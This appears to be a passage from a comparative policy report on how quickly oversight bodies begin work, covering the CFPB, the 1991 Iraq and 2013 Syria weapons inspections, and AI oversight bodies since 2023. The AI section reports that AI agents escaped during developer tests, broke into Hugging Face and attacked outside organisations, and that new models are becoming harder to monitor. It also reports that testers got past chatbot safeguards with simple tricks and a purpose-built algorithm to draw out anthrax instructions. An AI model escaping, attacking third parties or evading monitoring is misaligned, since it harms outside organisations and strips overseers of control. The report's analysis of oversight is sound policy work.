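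The overall result was better than the results for the core functions because communications accounted for 58 of the 102 items and 47 of the 67 green ratings. In the other four areas (staffing, complaints, information technology and the budget), the bureau earned 20 greens of a possible 44. On staffing it earned five of 13, and the auditors counted more than 400 vacancies in posts critical to its mission. Only 20 of 36 assistant directors were in place, one more than in June.

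The audit covered five areas that the bureau had chosen itself, and these did not include its main regulatory work of examining firms, enforcing the law and writing rules. GAO also gave the bureau's accounts a clean opinion in both 2011 and 2012, but it was checking financial statements and financial controls.

In March 2014, an audit of the bureau's examinations by its inspector general found that the bureau was late in issuing reports to the firms it had examined and had built up a backlog. Examiners had also departed from the standard definitions when they rated firms. These faults concern how the bureau handled its findings. Measuring how much the examiners had missed would have required re-examining the same firms or comparing the results with misconduct discovered in other ways.

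In September 2016 the bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million because its employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The misconduct dated back to 2011, the year the bureau began supervising the bank, and the press had reported on the bank's sales pressure in 2013. The bureau's examiners had caught deceptive selling at Capital One within a year of the bureau's opening, but the misconduct at Wells Fargo went on for years before the bureau punished it.

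### Milestone dates

The bureau has lost much of its capacity since 2025. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026) found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and had started one enforcement case since adopting new priorities, whereas it previously started between 8 and 56 a year. The staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, roughly the level of December 2012, according to GAO figures quoted in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. Management wants to cut the workforce by 67%, but a judge has put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a new director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

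The table separates the first examination, enforcement action and mortgage rule because they came so far apart.

| Milestone | Date | Time since legal start |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | 21 July 2010: Obama signs the Dodd-Frank Act | – |
| Opening | 21 July 2011: powers move to the bureau from seven agencies | 12 months |
| First output, examinations | Between 21 July 2011 and 15 February 2012: examiners begin on-site work at the largest banks | 12 to 19 months |
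| First output, enforcement | 18 July 2012: action against Capital One | 24 months |
| First output, mortgage rules | 10 January 2013: the bureau issues the rule on borrowers' ability to repay, which takes effect on 10 January 2014 | Almost 2 years 6 months; almost 3 years 6 months until it takes effect |
| Full coverage | Not reached by September 2012, when the nonbank examinations under way were at mortgage firms and payday lenders | More than 2 years 2 months |
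| Tested effectiveness | Mixed: July 2012, examiners' findings lead to the Capital One case; September 2016, the bureau penalises Wells Fargo for misconduct dating back to 2011 | 2 years to the first success; about 6 years to the Wells Fargo case |

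## Inspections begun within weeks: Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013

The CFPB opened a year after its founding law, and the OPCW's planners had four years before their first inspection, but two international missions started much faster. IAEA inspectors began work in Iraq 42 days after the UN Security Council ordered the country to disarm, and OPCW inspectors reached Damascus four days after the decision to send them. Both missions relied on people other organisations had already trained, and both governments had agreed to inspection under threat of attack. The inspectors dealt with declared weapons quickly but took years to learn what the governments had hidden.

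### Iraq: 42 days to the first inspection

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It had 15 days to declare them, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The Council assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq accepted on 6 April. On 18 April it declared some chemical weapons and 53 missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme.

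UNSCOM began as a few officials from the UN secretariat, and its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, started work on 24 April. There was no international inspectorate for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles that it could copy. It wrote only general plans in advance. The first teams worked out detailed procedures in Iraq, and later teams reused them, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

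The IAEA already had inspectors who knew Iraq's declared reactors. Its Director General, Hans Blix, set up an Action Team that reported directly to him, outside the safeguards department. The table shows when inspections began in each field, using dates from Fischer and the United Nations.

| Field | First inspection in 1991 | Days after the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 15 May | 42 |
| Chemical | 9 June | 67 |
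| Missiles | 30 June | 88 |
| Biological | By 2 August | 121 or fewer |

The order in which inspections began roughly matches the experience available in each field. The IAEA had inspected nuclear sites since 1962. Governments had rehearsed chemical inspections while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system.

### Inspectors on loan

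According to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), the first nuclear team had 34 people from 20 countries, including experienced IAEA safeguards staff, specialists in uranium enrichment and weapons technology supplied by governments, and experts in unexploded bombs and damaged buildings. The chief inspector, Demetrius Perricos, recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American national laboratory PNNL, that the team left Vienna on "a very old plane" from Romania's airline.

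UNSCOM had at most a dozen officers and experts at its New York headquarters in the first months. It recruited inspectors mainly from national defence laboratories and from the advisers to the chemical weapons talks in Geneva. Their governments generally paid their salaries, and UNSCOM paid for travel and living costs. Before each mission the inspectors gathered in Bahrain for a few days to a week of training, compared with 20 weeks at the OPCW. This was enough because they already knew how people make and store such weapons. Governments also lent aircraft, medical teams and laboratories, and two of them shared satellite images.

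Relying on borrowed staff caused problems that grew over time. Most inspectors took part in only one or two missions, and headquarters staff on loan stayed from a few months to a year. By 1993 UNSCOM had recognised that it needed people for longer, because the work required detailed knowledge of Iraq's past programmes. It was also hard to prove that people on a government's payroll answered only to the UN. Iraq accused UNSCOM of gathering intelligence for hostile states. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concedes that the close ties with a few governments created a strong perception of American influence.

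UNMOVIC was better prepared than its improvised 1991 predecessor. It hired most of its staff as UN employees and made them all take a training course. The 1991 body had started inspections within weeks, but UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until 2002, almost three years after the Security Council created it, because Iraq would not let them in.

UNSCOM's funding was also improvised. The Council ruled that Iraq should pay for the inspections, but Iraq refused until 1996 to sell oil on the UN's terms, so UNSCOM ran on frozen Iraqi assets and donations from governments. Ekéus (1991), in *Letter dated 4 December 1991 from the Executive Chairman*, reported that contributions from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had kept it running and that the shortage of funds would become critical early in 1992. By October 1996 it had spent close to $120 million, or about $22 million a year, not counting the salaries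 and equipment that governments provided. It was then less than three months from having to start shutting down. A share of Iraq's oil revenue, later set at 0.8%, then gave it a steady income.

### Powers with force behind them

On 14 May, the day before the first nuclear inspection, the UN and Iraq agreed on the inspectors' rights. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it. They could also copy documents, interview people, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad for analysis. These rights went far beyond the IAEA's routine access under safeguards.

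Iraq still tried to stop the inspectors. In June 1991 it refused the second nuclear team entry to two sites, Abu Ghraib and Falluja, and removed material from them, according to the IAEA. Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors approached lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September, inspectors found a large store of documents on the nuclear weapons programme and refused to hand them all back. Iraq held the inspectors in a car park for four days and released them after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement by its members.

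That December, Ekéus wrote that the inspectors got results "only where resolute stands are taken". UNMOVIC's lessons also describe military, political and economic pressure as "crucial". Economic sanctions were to remain until Iraq had disarmed, giving it another reason to cooperate. The pressure also explains much of the early speed. Iraq accepted the resolution in three days, whereas West Germany and its Euratom partners took almost seven years to bring a far less intrusive agreement into force.

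The threat became less effective with repeated use. Many Security Council members and inspectors had expected the work to last about a year, but it lasted more than seven. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that each crisis reduced the world's willingness to impose its will on Iraq. Iraq ended its cooperation in October 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors that December.

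### What the first year turned up

The nuclear inspectors made the most important early finds. They recovered the equipment from the lorries, and it turned out that Iraq had built it to separate uranium isotopes with magnets. By the end of October 1991 the inspectors had evidence of three secret enrichment methods and of work on a bomb design. Routine safeguards had missed all this because they covered only what Iraq declared. The 1991 inspectors had wider powers and better information. An Iraqi defector had described the magnetic method, and the United States told them where to look.

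UNSCOM's chemical inspectors had visited every declared storage site by 2 November 1991. At Al Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, they spent a month drawing up an inventory, which broadly agreed with Iraq's declaration. Most of the nerve agent there had decayed to less than 10% purity. By December, the missile inspectors had supervised the destruction of 62 missiles, 18 fixed launch pads and an assembled "supergun" with a 350-millimetre barrel.

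Ekéus reported that month that nothing found so far clearly contradicted Iraq's account of its missile force, though he considered the question open. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had hidden about 90 more missiles and over 24,000 chemical munitions. It had secretly destroyed most of them in the summer of 1991, while UN inspectors were working in the country. Destroying weapons without witnesses made it much harder for inspectors to establish how many Iraq had once had.

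### The biological programme

In August 1991 Iraq told the first biological inspection team that it had done only defensive research. It maintained this until 1 July 1995, when UNSCOM's evidence forced it to admit an offensive programme, though it still denied having put germs or toxins into weapons. That August General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted making biological weapons and handed over documents that had been hidden on a chicken farm. The inspectors had exposed the programme before the defection, but this took them four years, and the defection revealed the programme's extent.

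The account of Iraq's nerve agent VX changed similarly. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of much more, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005).

Iraq also delayed the long-term monitoring meant to prevent it from rearming. The Security Council approved the plans in October 1991, but Iraq did not accept them until November 1993. UNSCOM carried out 44 inspections in the 30 months before Iraq accepted the plans and conducted or began 29 in the ten months after (UNSCOM 1994). By December 1993 it had 135 staff in New York, Bahrain and Baghdad, more than half of them in Baghdad (UNSCOM 1993).

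UNMOVIC later judged that the inspections had largely succeeded and had deterred Iraq from restarting its banned programmes. The inspectors were judging their own work, but Kamel and other senior Iraqis also described the monitoring as a deterrent. The American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no militarily significant stockpiles, which also supports UNMOVIC's judgement.

### Syria: four days to Damascus

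On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. To avert the strikes, Syria agreed to a Russian-American plan to give up its chemical weapons and join the Chemical Weapons Convention, Army Technology (2013) reported. Syria gave the OPCW a first account of its programme on 19 September. The OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council approved the destruction plan on 27 September.

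An advance team of 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff drove from Beirut to Damascus on 1 October 2013, according to *News release from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2013). Five days later, Syrian workers began cutting up warheads, bombs and filling equipment with torches and angle grinders while the inspectors watched. The team had visited 11 sites by 17 October. iWitness News (2013) reported that on 31 October, a day before the deadline, the mission said it had seen all of Syria's declared critical production and filling equipment destroyed.

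The OPCW began inspections before the usual formal steps were complete. The convention took effect for Syria only on 14 October, and Syria filed its formal declaration only around 24 October, according to B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013). In 1997, inspectors had needed members' declarations before they could plan their visits. The Joint Mission's inspectors had already been at work for two weeks when the UN and the OPCW formally established it on 16 October.

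By 2013 the OPCW had been inspecting weapons sites for 16 years. It already had trained staff, equipment and written procedures, and most of its work had been watching countries destroy chemical weapons, which was also the task in Syria. The team of 19 sent to Syria was only a small part of its inspectorate.

The Syria mission was the OPCW's first in a country in the middle of a civil war, Rappler reported. The UN took charge of security, logistics and contacts with the government and opposition groups, and prepared a base in Cyprus for staff who did not need to be in Syria, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*.

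Breaking the machinery took a month, but the last shipment of chemicals did not leave until 23 June 2014, almost nine months after the decision. The first had left in early January. TASS put the total at 1,300 tons. Other governments again lent what the inspectors lacked, including Danish and Norwegian cargo ships and an American vessel that neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. When the Joint Mission ended on 30 September 2014, 12 former production facilities had still not been destroyed.

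Syria's declaration also turned out to be incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine the gaps, and Syria had to amend the declaration repeatedly over the following years. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had therefore kept or rebuilt some ability to use sarin after inspectors verified the removal of its declared stockpile.

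### One country at a time

Neither mission had to supervise on the scale of a permanent agency. By September 1994, after more than three years, the IAEA's Action Team had visited 151 sites in Iraq, whereas members of the OPCW, a permanent agency, had declared 5,460 industrial sites by the end of 2003. A government can easily lend a few dozen specialists for some weeks, but lending hundreds for decades would leave its own laboratories short of staff. The inspectors in Iraq and Syria also had the specific task of finding and destroying weapons, while most regulators have to judge ongoing, lawful activities.

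The threat of force would also be hard to reproduce. UNMOVIC warned that many of its lessons might not apply elsewhere, and thought its power to inspect anything anywhere was unlikely to be a model for other inspectorates. States join ordinary treaties voluntarily and negotiate limits before they do. A national government can compel companies without threatening war, so domestic regulators depend less on such pressure. The more useful precedent for them is borrowing experts, which gave UNSCOM a working inspectorate long before it could have trained one.

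### Milestone dates

Neither mission had its own founding law or treaty, so the times in the tables start from the decisions that ordered the inspections. For Iraq, the opening date is the day the UNSCOM chairman started work.

**Iraq**

| Milestone | Date | Time since legal start |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | 3 April 1991: the Security Council adopts Resolution 687 | – |
| Opening | 24 April 1991: Ekéus starts work | 3 weeks |
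| First output | 15 May 1991: first nuclear inspection; 9 June 1991: first chemical inspection | 6 weeks; almost 10 weeks |
| Full coverage, declared chemical storage sites | By 2 November 1991 | 7 months |
| Full coverage, long-term monitoring | Not before 1994, when the monitoring centre in Baghdad opens | At least 2 years 8 months |
| Tested effectiveness | Mixed: June 1991, inspectors catch Iraq moving undeclared enrichment equipment; July 1995, Iraq admits an offensive biological programme | Under 3 months; 4 years 3 months |

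**Syria**

| Milestone | Date | Time since legal start |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | 27 September 2013: the OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council approve the plan | – |
| Opening | 1 October 2013: the advance team reaches Damascus | 4 days |
| First output | 6 October 2013: inspectors supervise the first destruction | 9 days |
| Full coverage, declared production equipment | 31 October 2013: the mission has seen all the critical items destroyed | 5 weeks |
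| Full coverage, declared stockpile | 23 June 2014: the last shipment leaves Syria | Almost 9 months |
| Tested effectiveness | Failed for undeclared weapons: April 2017, sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun | 3 years 6 months |

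## AI oversight bodies since 2023

Most of the bodies that governments have set up since 2023 to oversee artificial intelligence started with staff but little or no legal power, unlike the inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991, who had wide powers from the start but had to improvise an organisation. Britain's AI Security Institute published its first tests of AI models 13 months after the government announced the institute's predecessor, but it cannot license or fine anyone. The European Union's AI Office opened in June 2024 but could not compel a developer to hand over information until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests three weeks later, and by early December the EU had not announced formal proceedings against any model developer under its AI law. In the United States, federal oversight still depends on the companies' consent.

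### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. At that point the responsible department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced models. In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

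The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament gives it power over companies, so it cannot keep a model off the market, demand access to one or impose a penalty. It therefore had no rules to write and no dates set in law to wait for, and could begin as soon as it had hired some researchers.

The UK AI Safety Institute published its first test results in May 2024. They covered five publicly available models, which the institute did not name. Several answered chemistry and biology questions at about the level of someone with a doctorate, and simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five.

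Testing a model before release requires the developer's agreement. Leading companies promised at Bletchley to cooperate with governments on such tests. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and that November the institute and its American counterpart published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. In December 2025 it published an overview of two years of testing, which the UK government described as the first of its kind (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

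The work needs unusual skills. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm they had built.

By August 2025 the institute employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It has since reported more than 100 technical staff. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Hogarth told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. Its senior staff include Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI.

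### Hiring at the EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The office opened six weeks before the AI Act, which it would help enforce, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Euronews (2024) reported that the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 contained no extra money for the European AI Office, and that Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries asking where the funds would come from and whether the office would have enough staff. Transformer later put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the UK AI Safety Institute started with.

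The table compares the Commission's plans with what it later reported. The 2024 figures come from Euronews and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from Transformer. The 2026 count comes from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and the last plan comes from a European Commission recruitment notice (2026).

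| Date | Planned staff | Reported staff |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100: 80 recruits and 20 transfers from within the Commission | – |
| May 2024 | More than 140 at the opening on 16 June | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 35 more by the end of the year, or about 160 in all | More than 125 |
| Mid-2026 | About 40 more on contracts during 2027 | More than 140 |

The office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its first day, and it seems to have missed the target of 160 staff for the end of 2025. The headcount also overstates how many people supervise advanced models, because the office also promotes AI research and business. Its safety unit had just over 40 staff in 2026, most with technical backgrounds.

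Pay is one reason for the slow hiring. In December 2024 the European AI Office advertised posts for legal and policy officers at roughly €4,100 to €8,600 a month, lightly taxed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). These salaries are good for most European professions, but technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year, and the Commission's fixed pay scales leave little room to negotiate.

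Staff must be EU citizens, which narrows the field further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that there was probably also an unwritten preference for a balance of nationalities. Many Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States or London. Applications take several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. In 2025, at least two of the office's staff left for the British institute.

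The office attracted some well-qualified people, including a researcher from Oxford and RAND and others from Google and the British institute. In two rounds in 2024 it recruited 27 technology specialists. Senior posts were harder to fill. In autumn 2025, after the first duties on model developers had begun, the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. By the start of August 2026, up to 20 months later, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

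Estimates of how many staff the office needs vary, and most come from people who want stricter enforcement. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Even the lower figure is about four times the size of the safety unit, though some compliance staff also supervise these models. The 40 contract posts planned for 2027 would close part of the gap, but the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel them, partly because governments are still negotiating the EU's next long-term budget.

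### From first duties to enforcement powers

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over the model.

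For the first year nobody could enforce these duties. EUbusiness reported that the Commission had promised to spend that year helping companies comply, especially those that signed a voluntary code of practice. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model developers, calls the office's approach in this period "very cooperative".

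On 2 August 2026 the office gained three powers over these developers, which it would normally use in sequence:

1. It can require a developer to provide documents and other information.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer has to give access, if necessary to the source code.
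3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the market.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules include how a developer provides access and how it can reply to preliminary findings. The delay did no visible harm, but the Commission had had two years to prepare the rules.

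The AI Office's powers do not yet apply equally to every model, because developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The start date for their largest task, enforcing the rules for high-risk uses, has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission proposed the delay because technical standards and the bodies that check products against them were not ready. The amendments that delayed these rules also gave the AI Office more work, including sole supervision of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model.

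### The first requests for information

The office used its first power within a month. Mätzler dates the first information requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

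One set of questions covered safety, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The office could send this second set without making a technical judgement about whether a model was dangerous, since it only had to see that a document was missing.

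The August letters were probably binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". When the office supervises finished AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the office can fine it for a misleading answer. The August letters went to developers of general-purpose models, and requests to them come under a different article of the Act. Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding, and Christoph writes that a developer that does not respond can face a fine.

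These requests came 25 months after the AI Act entered into force, mostly because the Act postponed the office's powers by two years. The office made them 22 days after those powers took effect. Governments intended the postponement to give companies and the office time to prepare, but the office was still short of senior staff more than halfway through it.

### The agent incidents

The first hard case arose just before the Commission's powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. More than 700 agents, autonomous copies of the models, took part. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents.

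On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It also asked what the companies had changed since the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

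Virkkunen's account is the best available evidence of how well the supervision works. She said that both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the law requires, but that the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. If so, even an honest report may be incomplete, and the office would need its own means of checking. The office has the legal power to run its own evaluations but has not announced that it has run any.

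Several civil society groups and researchers raised this problem in a letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the office to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

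Bloomberg's sources said in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case will raise the question of whether the AI Act applies, which lawyers dispute, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could answer that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their research properly. The argument has some force, because an agent that attacks an outside company is acting outside the laboratory, but no court has ruled on it.

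Even if the Commission opens a case soon, a fine is probably years away. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, whose main duties began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against the social network X that December and fined it two years later. At the same pace, a case opened around the end of 2026 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. Christoph notes that the platform team had more staff than the AI Office and long experience of competition cases, so the AI Office could be slower. A company might also end a case early by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

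### The American centre and the state laws

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The institute got its first director in February 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that August to give it access to new models before release. It published its first test, conducted jointly with the British institute, in November. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like the British institute, it cannot license a model or fine a developer, and it depends on companies for access.

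American states have passed binding AI laws sooner than Congress. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect three months later, on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California could start quickly partly because it gave the work to existing offices.

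New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, just over a year later. It requires developers to have safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state is setting up an office to oversee developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers.

The state laws concern published plans and reports, which an official can check without testing a model. The time between a law's signing and its first duty therefore shows how fast a state can begin collecting information, but it is little evidence of how long a state would need to build a team that can judge whether a safety plan is adequate.

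### What followed the White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 called for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on the signatories' models, but it did not create a regulator. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members named at the time were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an undersecretary of defense and the director of the government's personnel office, who, like Clayton, have other full-time jobs.

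The authority of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is unclear. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said it would coordinate federal work on AI and deal with groups including companies, consumers and religious organisations. But El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that nothing published by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton said the group would look at existing law and consider what Congress could do, although Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI.

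The Super Intelligence Force started work on 16 October with 120 days to report, giving it until mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The voluntary accord provides no penalty for a company that does not report incidents.

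On 3 December the force met the signatories and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" for an independent committee of each board to review compliance.

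These dates fall only three to four months after the signing because the companies are doing the work themselves. The auditors will answer first to the companies that hire them, and the White House has not said who will check the auditors' work or what will happen if a company misses a date. Two months after the signing, the promised oversight consisted of a schedule for the companies and a task force that had yet to write its report.

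### Milestone dates

Neither the British institute nor CAISI has a founding law, so the table's count for each body starts on the day its government announced it. They also issue no licences or binding rules, so their first published tests count as their first output.

| Milestone | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal start | 24 April 2023: the government announces the taskforce | 24 January 2024: the Commission adopts the founding decision | 1 November 2023: the government announces the institute |
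| Opening | June 2023: Hogarth becomes chair (2 months) | 16 June 2024: the office begins work (almost 5 months) | February 2024: the first director takes charge (3 months) |
| First output | May 2024: first published tests (13 months) | 24 August 2026: first formal requests for information (2 years 7 months) | November 2024: first published test (just over 12 months) |
| Full coverage | Not applicable: no law sets which models it must test | Not reached by December 2026; older models have until August 2027 to comply | Not applicable: no law sets which models it must test |
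| Tested effectiveness | No known independent test of its findings | Not shown by December 2026, when the office had learned of some incidents from the press | No known independent test of its findings |

Several dates that will show more about these bodies were still ahead in early December 2026.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Signatories of the White House accord hire external auditors |
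| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Signatories have minimum standards for internal controls |
| Mid-February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force reports |
| During 2027 | The EU AI Office hires about 40 contract staff, if the budget allows |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the EU market before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | The EU's rules for most high-risk AI systems apply |
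| 2 August 2028 | The EU's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

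## What made some agencies faster than others

All ten bodies in the table below opened within a year of their legal start, half within about two months. They differed far more after that, with first output taking nine days in Syria and 31 months at the EU AI Office. The NRC alone supervised its whole field from the day it opened, though only on paper, because it took over its predecessor's licence holders.

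Times are in months from the legal start. "More than" marks a milestone the agency had not reached by the last date on record. Preparation is the planning time before the opening, including any before the legal start. The NRC continued its predecessor's licensing and inspections without a break, so its first output dates from its opening day. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Body | Opening | First output | Full coverage | Tested effectiveness | Staff at opening | Share inherited | Preparation |
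|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 1 | 23 or less | 93 for large industrial states; more than 657 for all | Failed at 256 | 70 | All | About 36 |
| NRC | 3 | 3 | 3, on paper | Poor at 63 | – | Most | 3 |
| OPCW | Under 1 | 1 to 2 | 9 to 10 for weapons sites; more than 80 for industry | Not shown by 80 | About 300 | None | 52 |
| TSA | 3 | 6 | 12 for passengers; more than 26 for bags; more than 13 for other transport | Not shown by 39 | About 15 | None, but it kept the airlines' contractors | 3 |
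| CFPB | 12 | 12 to 19 | More than 26 | Mixed: 24 and 74 | Almost 500 | About a third | 14 |
| Iraq inspections | Under 1 | 1 to 2 | 7 for declared chemical stores; 32 or more for monitoring | Mixed: 3 and 51 | 12 at most | None; most on loan | Under 1 |
| Syria mission | Under 1 | Under 1 | 1 for production equipment; 9 for the stockpile | Failed at 42 | 33 | None; all on loan | Under 1 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2 | 13 | Not applicable | No known test | 1 researcher | – | 2 |
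| EU AI Office | 5 | 31 | More than 34 | Not shown by 34 | Fewer than the 140 planned | A fifth, as planned | 5 |
| US CAISI | 3 | 12 | Not applicable | No known test | – | – | 3 |

The staff figures are only roughly comparable because the TSA's dates from the month before it opened and the OPCW's from a few weeks after it opened, while the IAEA's covers all of 1970.

### Inherited staff and old habits

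The NRC is the clearest case of an agency opening faster because it inherited an existing organisation. Congress created it by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The AEC had been separating the two jobs for years. It set up a regulatory organisation in 1957, moved its director of regulation to another town in 1963 and gave him his own budget from 1971, according to GAO's 1980 audit. The founding law made this working organisation independent, which took 100 days.

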